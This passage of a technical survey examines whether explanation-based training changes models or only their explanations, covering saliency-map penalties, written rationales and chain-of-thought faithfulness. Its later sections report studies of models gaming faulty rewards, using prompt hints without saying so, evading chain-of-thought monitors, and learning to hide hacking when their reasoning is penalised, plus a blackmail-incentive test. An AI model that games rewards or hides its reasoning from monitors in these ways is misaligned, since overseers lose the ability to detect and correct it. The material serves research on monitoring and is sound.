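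Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, did something similar with data about people. They penalised the gradient on a sensitive feature such as gender, race or age, using a penalty very close to that of Ross and colleagues. Six explanation methods then ranked the feature as much less important, often as the least important of all. Accuracy on test data fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and 7% to 19% of the predictions changed. But the penalised model was more accurate than a model trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that it was still using the feature.

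Gender has only two values in these data, so the gradient at each value is little guide to how the model's output changes between them. As with the steps in brightness, the output can be flat around both values and still differ from one to the other. Nearly identical penalties can therefore either stop the model from using a bad cue or only hide that it does.

### Directions the data never take

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric reason why saliency maps are so easy to change. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradients of this score are its weights, so they reveal the discrimination.

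The bank now adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 × income. The expression 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero for everyone, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible.

These gradients correctly describe the new formula. If an applicant's income rose by one unit while the tax stayed the same, the score would rise by 400.1. But no such applicant exists, and the bank's actual decisions still depend mainly on gender.

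With images, a model's saliency map can change much more without its outputs changing. If the data vary in only d directions within a D-dimensional space, the model's outputs on the data determine its gradient in those d directions and leave it free in all the others. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient map within a mean squared error of d/D of the target (with the gradients suitably scaled). For example, if digits with 784 pixels varied in only 15 directions, the error would be at most 0.02. The theorem idealises the data as lying exactly on a smooth surface, but training produced close approximations to such classifiers in practice.

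They fix this by keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this gives 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. Applying the method to images requires first estimating those directions from the data.

### Testing the model instead of the map

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites *Right for the Right Reasons* as a standard reference, but uses a different kind of relevance map to steer vision transformers away from misleading cues. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) warns that training only the correct class's map to match a human one may not be enough, because networks can learn persuasive but misleading maps. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) tested the models' behaviour by planting false cues in the training data, and its explanation-trained models were the most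 accurate on clean test data. In *GridVQA-X* (2026), a loss of this type helps produce one model that follows the right regions and another that uses planted shortcuts, which gives researchers known cases for testing explanation methods.

The most detailed comparison is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which adds three kinds of cue to pictures of clothing: a coloured square, a matching background and a colour tint over the whole picture. Penalties on the saliency map increased the share of the map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures that show only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the maps less. This worked best for the square and the background, because masking out the rest of the picture leaves the tint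 on the garment.

The researchers also showed each model the garment without the cue and the cue without the garment, and subtracted its accuracy on the second from its accuracy on the first. Garment-only training produced the most reliable shift towards the garment, but it did not make the maps more faithful. With a strongly misleading background, it improved the model's behaviour but lowered the faithfulness scores of all six kinds of map. Conversely, a map that highlights the coloured square can be very faithful if the model relies on the square.

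We can check whether the penalty changed the model or only its map by using new inputs in which the cue and the real evidence point to different answers, such as a 7 with the grey square of a 3. If the model tends to answer "3", it is still using the square, whatever its map shows. If its accuracy on many such pictures matches that of a network trained without the squares, it no longer depends on them. Repeating the training with random masks shows whether the marked regions caused the improvement. Changing the square's brightness is better than erasing the square, because a picture without one may be unlike anything in the training data.

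This test requires knowing what the misleading cue is. Saliency maps can help find it, as they did with the grey square, but they are better evidence before training penalises them.

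## Written reasons produced beside the answer

A saliency map can show where the evidence is, but not how it supports the answer. To explain how, developers train models to write reasons in ordinary sentences, usually by imitating reasons that people wrote. This training favors plausible reasons, but it also adjusts parameters that produce the answer, so learning to explain can change what the model relies on.

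### Three set-ups

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written reasons to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". A worker gave the reason "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

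Written reasons are appealing partly because they are harder to guess than labels. The dataset contains giveaways, such as the word "nobody", which appears mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, but a similar network trained to write reasons wrote correct ones for only about 7. However, a model that sees both sentences could still use the giveaway for its label and the full text for its reason.

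There are three common ways to combine a reason with an answer:

- Answer, then explain: the model gives its answer and then writes a reason, which cannot affect that answer.
- Explain, then answer: the model writes a reason, then answers using both the question and the reason, which can affect the answer but need not.
- Pipeline: one model writes a reason, and a second, separately trained model answers from the reason alone.

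In the first set-up, learning to write reasons can still affect the answers, because the two tasks share parameters.

Camburu and colleagues compared the first set-up with the third. Their answer-then-explain model labelled 83.96% of the pairs correctly, practically the same as the 84.01% for a model that gave no reasons, but only 35% of its reasons were correct in a hand-checked sample. The best pipeline was less accurate, at 81.71%, but 64% of its reasons were correct. These differences aren't purely an effect of the order, because the researchers chose the first model for its accuracy and the pipeline for its text. The best pipeline also had an attention mechanism, and only 50% of the reasons were correct without it.

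They argue that when the pipeline gives a correct label, we can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons. That is true of the second model, which sees only the reason. But the first model has to work out roughly what the answer is before it can write a reason for it, and the reason may not describe how it worked the answer out.

A reason may also give the second model too little information. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", but it equally explains why the same statement contradicts "There is no person in the park". *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) measured this problem using T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. When T5 saw only the possible answers to a set of commonsense questions and the human-written reasons, it chose correctly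 in 84.8% of cases. When it also saw the questions, it reached 90.4%. On a later version of the dataset, the scores were further apart, at 68.6% and 80.8%. On e-SNLI, where the instructions had asked workers for self-contained reasons, the gap was only about one percentage point.

### Whether the answer and the reason depend on the same words

The answer-then-explain loss does not prevent a large network from learning to answer and to imitate human reasons as two separate skills. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a related argument that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works.

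In the first of two tests on T5 models that wrote an answer followed by a reason, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If answering and explaining were separate skills, one might fail while the other still worked. On the commonsense questions, both held up until the variance of the noise reached about 15, and both had failed by 20. When asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model at variance 15 still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it repeated parts of the question and gave "a hamburger is a hamburger" as its reason.

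In the second test, they used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the answer, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model. Hiding these words made the reasons worse than hiding random words did. Conversely, hiding the words that mattered most for the reason lowered answer accuracy more than hiding random words did, but less than hiding the words that mattered most for the answer.

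The noise test is weak evidence of a close connection, because enough noise in the input would ruin any two skills that depend on it. The second test is more specific, but because it involves retraining, it partly measures which words are useful for both tasks rather than which words the original model used.

Even if the answer and the reason depend on exactly the same parts of the input, the reason may still be unfaithful. Suppose the second sentence is "Nobody is outside", and the model answers "contradiction" because "nobody" usually goes with that label. It then writes that a man walking down the street must be outside. The answer and the reason both depend on "nobody", but the reason describes a comparison that the model didn't use to reach its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call shared dependence necessary but not sufficient for a reason to be faithful.

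### Reasons that give the answer away

Written reasons are also prone to label leakage. One of the commonsense questions asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and offers passing out, death and exhaustion as answers. A model in the study by Hase and colleagues wrote "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can pick "exhaustion" from this sentence without reading the question, but the sentence doesn't explain why the model preferred that answer to passing out.

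As a formula, Hase and colleagues' correction, which gives leaking and non-leaking reasons equal weight, is

$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Here x_i is the question, ê_i the reason and ŷ_i the model's answer. Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the observer, another T5 model, correctly predicts the answer from the items after the bar, and 0 otherwise. The group k_i is 1 if the observer can predict the answer from the reason alone, and n_k is the size of group k. The marathon reason leaks but still scores +1, because the observer could not predict the answer without it.

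The table shows how often the observer predicted the answer with the help of the reason, and the corrected gain in percentage points.

| Source of the reasons | Commonsense: predicted | Commonsense: corrected gain | Sentence pairs: predicted | Sentence pairs: corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Answer, then explain | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| One model, reason written without seeing the answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
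| Explain, then answer | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| A reason for every option, then choose | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

On the commonsense questions, the answer-then-explain model's reasons look better than human ones before the correction, but have no advantage after it. The last method did best, and its reasons can affect its choice. But it writes a supporting reason for every option, including those it rejects, so the reason for the chosen option doesn't explain why the model chose it. On the sentence pairs, its margin over people is well within the uncertainty of about 4.5 points.

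People's ratings of the reasons depended most strongly on whether the observer could guess the answer from the reason alone. Training a model to write reasons that people rate highly could therefore increase leakage. Hase and colleagues tried to train against it by adding this term to the loss, averaged over the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}=-\alpha\log p(\hat y\mid x,\hat e)+(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y\mid\hat e)$$

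The term is low when the observer can predict the answer from the question and the reason together, but not from the reason alone. For the answer-then-explain model, leakage on the commonsense questions fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. The corrected scores improved in some cases, but only one of four changes was statistically significant. The observer was trained alongside the model, so the two could in principle develop private meanings for words, much as a selector and predictor can develop a code.

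### Agents that learn to explain

Hase and colleagues found that none of these set-ups significantly changed accuracy. The models may still have used different features, because different features can give the same answers on familiar data. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested models on cases where the features give different answers.

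In one experiment, agents trained by reinforcement learning had to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room, such as the only green one. During training, an extra output of the network learned to predict program-generated explanations of the objects' properties and of why a choice was right or wrong. The agents never received these explanations as input, so the explanations could help only by shaping the network's internal features. Agents with the extra output solved over 90% of the tasks. In a 3D room, agents without it did little better than chance, although the reward alone was in principle enough to learn from.

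In another experiment, the rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the reward which feature mattered. Some agents also learned explanations, which for each agent mentioned only one of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color, while those trained with them chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same for all the agents, so the explanations must have changed what they learned.

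The agents could even learn to experiment. In each of three rounds, an agent could use a magic wand to change one object's color, shape or texture. It then picked an object and received a reward if that object was unique in the feature that counted, which varied from game to game. A fourth round had no wand and ten times the reward. Only the agents that learned to predict explanations learned to use the wand to find out which feature counted. The explanations named that feature, which is a strong hint, but the agents did not have that hint in the test.

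Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having more text to predict. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help either. These results support training on explanations, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful. An agent that has learned only explanations about shape would probably still cite shape when it chose by another feature.

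### When reasons make language models more dependent on cues

Language models gained less consistently. For *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), Ross, Peters and Marasović fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on the e-SNLI pairs and on commonsense questions. They trained some to give only the answer and others to follow it with a reason, using reasons written by people. They then tested the models on examples where a cue from the training data points to the wrong answer, such as a pair that contains "nobody" but is not a contradiction.

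With 1,000 training pairs, reasons raised the accuracy of BART-large, one of the bigger models, on these hard examples from 73.8% to 75.9%. But with much more data, up to 100,000 pairs, reasons made most of the models worse on hard examples. Reasons also made two versions of T5 worse at every data size on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on surface patterns. On commonsense questions, some of the larger models improved, but smaller ones often got worse at the largest data size.

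A model can keep relying on a cue and still achieve a low loss, because it can take its answer from the cue and then write a good reason that fits the answer. This doesn't explain why reasons would increase the reliance, and the experiments don't establish why.

The content of the reasons mattered. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the reasons across sentence pairs, the gain of 2.0 points on hard examples became a loss of 2.5. On the hard commonsense questions, reasons why the right answer is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but reasons why the other options are wrong lowered it by 3.7. For a question about where to get a dog, the second kind is mostly about streets, parks and rugs, with very little about pet stores. These reasons are also longer, but cutting them to the length of the others didn't make them helpful. Within each family of models, the larger ones generally benefited more.

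Explanations seem to help most when they address the specific example and provide information the answers don't. In the odd-one-out experiment, the rewards were consistent with using either color or shape. Explanations can also add more to a thousand labels than to a hundred thousand, which leave less undetermined. Making the answer depend more directly on the explanation may also help. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a model to select sentences as evidence and to keep its answer when it saw only those sentences. With this and two other extra objectives, the model relied less on the claim or question alone.

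### Fine-tuning with reasons in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use larger models and usually take the reasons from other language models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks with the reason placed before the answer. On all four arithmetic datasets, accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher than with training on answers alone, but it was lower on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gains tended to be larger on harder tasks.

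To find the cause of the losses, Zhu and colleagues replaced the reasons with meaningless markers of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of answer-only training, so the content of the reasons had caused the losses. They also examined 100 questions that the answer-only models got right and the models trained with reasons got wrong. The reasoning was illogical or off the point in 75 cases, merely repeated the question in 23, and contradicted the answer in only two. In this setting, a bad reason can evidently lead the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) proposes training models to correct faulty reasons as well, so that they learn to rely on valid reasoning instead of shortcuts from question to answer.

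In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found more consistent benefits when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations. Adding explanations to the ratings reduced the model's test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality measure. But some of the benefit did not come from explaining. On film dialogue, the squared error in ratings of naturalness was 0.0192 without explanations and 0.0138 with them. Random words taken from explanations of the same rating reduced the error to 0.0172, over a third of the improvement from full explanations. Random dictionary words gave no improvement (0.0194).

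Shah and colleagues suggest that the jumbled words act as a regulariser, which recalls the image models that improved when people marked the wrong regions. The words may also have hinted at the rating, since "repetitive" is presumably more common in explanations of low scores. Either way, better ratings don't show that the model learned the reasoning in the explanations.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a result much like the odd-one-out experiment. Researchers first trained two models on documents that attributed cheese preferences to a value, using a different value for each model, and then fine-tuned both on identical data about such preferences. Each model then showed preferences in line with its value in areas the fine-tuning data did not cover, such as art and transportation. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to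 explain the behavior as a consequence of the value, and presenting the two together was not enough.

Anthropic also found that teaching its model Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better than demonstrations of good behavior, which were often insufficient. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in a test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3%.

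These figures are good evidence that reasons can change behavior, but they don't measure whether the model's stated reasons are the ones it acts on. Capable models can still give unfaithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that weak models gave less faithful explanations, but that size made little consistent difference beyond a modest level of ability. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians in one traffic dilemma, a model chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

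## Chain of thought when only the answer is rewarded

Reinforcement learning on answers, unlike training on written reasons, gives a model no examples of what its explanation should look like. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program rewards the response if the answer is correct, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. This outcome reward depends only on the answer, but training also changes the chain of thought.

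### How the reward reaches the reasoning

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of G responses to each question q. Each response z_i is a single sequence of tokens, with the reasoning first and the answer at the end. The response's advantage A_i is its reward minus the group's average reward. In the version used by Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, training moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

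$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid z_{i,<t},\,q)$$

Here L_i is the length of response i, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the question and the preceding tokens. The inner sum runs over the whole response, so every reasoning token gets the same advantage as the answer.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses, including those in any false step or invented justification.

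A phrase becomes more common if it tends to come before right answers, for whatever reason. If it is equally common in right and wrong responses, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it over many questions. The formula doesn't compare the text with the model's internal computation, so training neither reinforces accurate descriptions that don't help with the answer nor corrects inaccurate ones that do no harm.

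Rewarding only the answer can make a model's chain of thought hard for people to read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were often hard to follow.

### The first tests

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. They added cues to the prompt, such as example questions that favoured a particular answer. The models followed the cues, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for their answers.

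In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead changed the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on human preferences rather than checked answers. On algebra problems, writing out the full chain first changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without any reasoning.

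Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve on answering directly, so the benefit did not come just from processing more tokens. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could solve more of the questions without writing anything. Whether a model needs its chain of thought therefore depends on both the model and the task.

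### When the model can't do without the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before producing a token. Writing an intermediate result and reading it back allows more steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of passes through such a network can reach as the inputs get longer. They prove that, however a model was trained, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if we replace its chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler.

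The main test uses the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron looking the same. The model reads a sequence of rotations and must name the single rotation with the same overall effect. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on long sequences can be no better than guessing, or 1 in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result as their chain of thought were right every time, even for 128 rotations. When their chains were replaced, accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models still depended on their chains after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. They solved 71% to 80% of sequences of 32 rotations with their chains and fewer than 2% without them.

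Without writing anything, a network could still track short sequences of rotations, about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a problem of fixed size given to a very large model.

He and colleagues found that erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open models on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those models rely heavily on their chains, but the problems may not require one, because a model trained to answer directly might do better than these models did with their chains erased. A model can also rely on a chain that doesn't faithfully explain its answer. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

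If a model can do without the text, outcome training may let it become irrelevant. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks and measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

The chain has T tokens, and p_k is the probability the model assigns to the final answer given only the first k. JS measures how far apart two probabilities are. If p_k stays at 90% from the first token to the last, CIR is zero.

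CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also asked a second model for the answer, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question added. On 17 tasks, the two answers agreed less often as training went on. On tasks where both CIR and this agreement ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. Where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, both measures reliably rose.

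Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. This suggests that useful steps would have helped the model, but it had failed to find them by itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a task of following links through a graph, where rewarding answers teaches step-by-step reasoning only with the right training data.

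Other recent results also give little reason to expect outcome rewards to make reasoning more faithful. *FaithRL* (2026) reports that GRPO did not meaningfully increase the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supports. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often fell during training in models that process both pictures and text.

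### Hints that need no working out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Training that rewarded only the answer raised the rate of mentioning hints modestly at first, but then the improvement stalled. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

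The plateau makes sense because only the answer is rewarded. Training can encourage a model to write out more of the reasoning it needs, but a model needs no reasoning to copy "the answer is C", and it gets no reward for saying that it copied.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. Young gave similar hints to 12 open models and found that they mentioned the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of judging the same responses gave averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. The results also depend on whether one reads the reasoning or the final answer text. In a separate count based on keywords, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer text in 55.4% of cases.

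Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of a network's computation. When they allowed models more tokens, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but if the hint decided the answer, a chain that omits it still leaves out the main reason for that answer.

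*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chain of thought as rationalization, which justifies an answer the model can reach anyway, from chain of thought as computation, which the model needs to reach its answer. The paper compares simple hints with complex hints that take some calculation to use. Gemini models often followed the simple hints without saying so. They seldom followed the complex hints, and when they did, they worked through the hints openly.

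*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families. One of its complex hints gives the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2 and the answer is C. The rate of unacknowledged use of simple hints was 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, depending on the model. For complex hints, it was at most 5 points above the baseline.

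Models that rarely follow complex hints may be unable to decode them or simply not inclined to use them. The evaluation organisation METR avoided this ambiguity by prompting models to use the hints reliably, on mathematics questions they could not otherwise solve. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the hint. Only three plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the hint.

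This is a looser standard than that of Chen, Benton and colleagues, because a model could pass by writing out the calculation without disclosing where it came from. Models often failed the stricter standard even on complex clues. The looser standard may be enough for monitoring. A detector given the question and the model's response, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR acknowledges that its unusual prompt may have made the models mention clues more often.

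The tasks that require written reasoning change as models improve. Dhoot and Hao found that most models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. That is good news for now, but further training could remove this habit.

### A faulty reward that the text never mentions

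In the hint experiments, the cue is in the prompt, so a monitor may only have to detect that the reasoning repeats it. Yan and Hewitt studied a harder case, in which the model learns to misbehave from the reward itself. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts. One copy received a correct reward for doing the stated task, and the other a faulty reward for doing something else.

| Task | Correct reward | Faulty reward | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, faulty reward |
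|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Stays within the limit | Exceeds the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judge two responses that people liked equally | Gives them equal scores | Gives Gemini's response 0.9 and Claude's 0.1 | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write a program | Passes all ten tests | Passes some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A response counts as a hack if it scores higher on the faulty reward than on the correct one. The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano. The average hack rate was 0.87 with the faulty reward and 0.05 in the controls.

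A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the prompt, the stated task and the chain of thought, but not the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only about 18% of the hacks. In the length task, models wrote responses up to three times the limit after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In the programming task, some chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A weaker monitor did worse overall. On the judging task, even GPT-5.6 Luna caught almost none of the hacks, because the models rarely wrote about favouring Gemini.

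Yan and Hewitt summarise monitorability with two scores. The simpler one multiplies two rates:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty reward})\times P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{correct reward})$$

The average score was 0.17. For comparison, a monitor that flagged 18% of the responses from faulty-reward models and none from the controls would score 0.18. The other score, which averaged 0.13, measures how well the monitor identifies individual hacks, so it also counts as errors any flags on responses in which a faulty-reward model didn't hack.

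The contradiction between prompt and reward is not the whole cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average scores on the length task fell slightly further, although gpt-oss-120b's scores rose.

The text was relevant to the hack. Yan and Hewitt gave the chains from the length task to the original models, which had never received the faulty reward, and had them write the responses. These responses exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. Many of the chains listed a lot of topics to cover, which leads to a long response, without stating length as the goal. So a chain of thought can strongly influence the output without showing a reader what the model has learned to do.

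### Describing the reward in the prompt

The models mostly wrote about what was in their prompts, so Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to add a description of the real reward to the prompt. They don't need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward. During a first training run, they save responses and their rewards. Another language model reads some of these and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most increases the original model's reward when they add it to the prompt.

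They then restart training from the original model and add the description to the prompt for half of the responses in each group. They leave it out of the prompt when they update the model, so the model learns to mention the reward without being told about it. They don't add the description for every response because, when they did so in early experiments, nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the reward. Mentioning it then made no difference to a response's advantage, so training did not favour it.

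The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%. Monitorability rose by 42 points on the simpler score and by 24 on the other. The chains now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On the programming task, the new chains also made the original models' hacking rate 28 points higher than the earlier chains had, so the new text influenced behaviour as well as describing it.

The remedy makes hacking easier to see but does little to reduce it. The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, and most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where the rate fell to 0.45 and monitorability did not improve. False alarms also increased, most among the correctly trained judges. These judges were rewarded for giving equal scores, and the monitor found it suspicious when their chains of thought included this aim "regardless of response quality". The method also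 requires a second training run, with a description good enough to raise the reward.

### When a penalty on the output spreads to the reasoning

Developers may also penalise outputs that look bad, such as a message telling the user that the model has tampered with a test. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that such penalties can also make the reasoning less revealing, even though nobody grades the reasoning.

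Penalizing the output can change the reasoning because the same model writes both. Parameter changes that make the model less likely to mention tampering in the output can also make it less likely to do so in the reasoning. The GRPO formula suggests a second way this can happen. A chain of thought that discusses tampering is more likely to lead to an output that mentions it, which is penalized. Training then lowers the probability of every token in that response, including the honest reasoning. Chains that avoid the subject tend to lead to outputs that avoid it too, so training makes those chains more likely.

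Developers who hide the reasoning from the grader avoid rewarding or penalising it directly, but training can still affect it.

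## Chain of thought when the reasoning text is itself rewarded or penalised

A developer who finds a model writing about how to cheat on a test may want to penalise that reasoning. But the penalty applies to the text, so the model can avoid it either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Other developers instead train models to disclose what influenced their answers.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

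Suppose a model must write a program that passes some tests, and earns a reward of 1 if it does. It can hack the tests, which always works, or try to solve the problem, which works a third of the time. In a group of eight responses, four hack the tests and mention this in the reasoning, one hacks them silently, and three are honest attempts, of which one succeeds. A grader subtracts a penalty whenever the reasoning mentions hacking. In GRPO, each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

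| Penalty | Open hack | Silent hack | Honest attempt (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.08 |

A larger penalty lowers the group's average reward, which raises the advantage of the silent hack and of the honest attempts by the same amount. No penalty on the text can make an honest attempt earn more reward than a silent hack, because the silent hack always earns the full reward.

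Now suppose the model can't hack the tests without first working out how in writing, so the reasoning in all five hacks mentions the hack. With a penalty of 1, each hack has an advantage of −0.13 and the honest attempts average +0.21, so the same penalty now teaches the model to stop hacking.

Which solution is easier to learn therefore depends largely on whether the model needs the text to carry out the behaviour. It also depends on how often the model already misbehaves silently, since training can only reinforce responses it produces. The task reward matters too, because if the developer fixes the tests so that hacks fail, honest attempts get more reward than either kind of hack.

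The penalties on saliency maps had the same two outcomes: some networks stopped using the wrong evidence, and others only stopped showing it.

### A training run at Google

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that models under direct pressure not to write about misbehaving could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more recent figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning.

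During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

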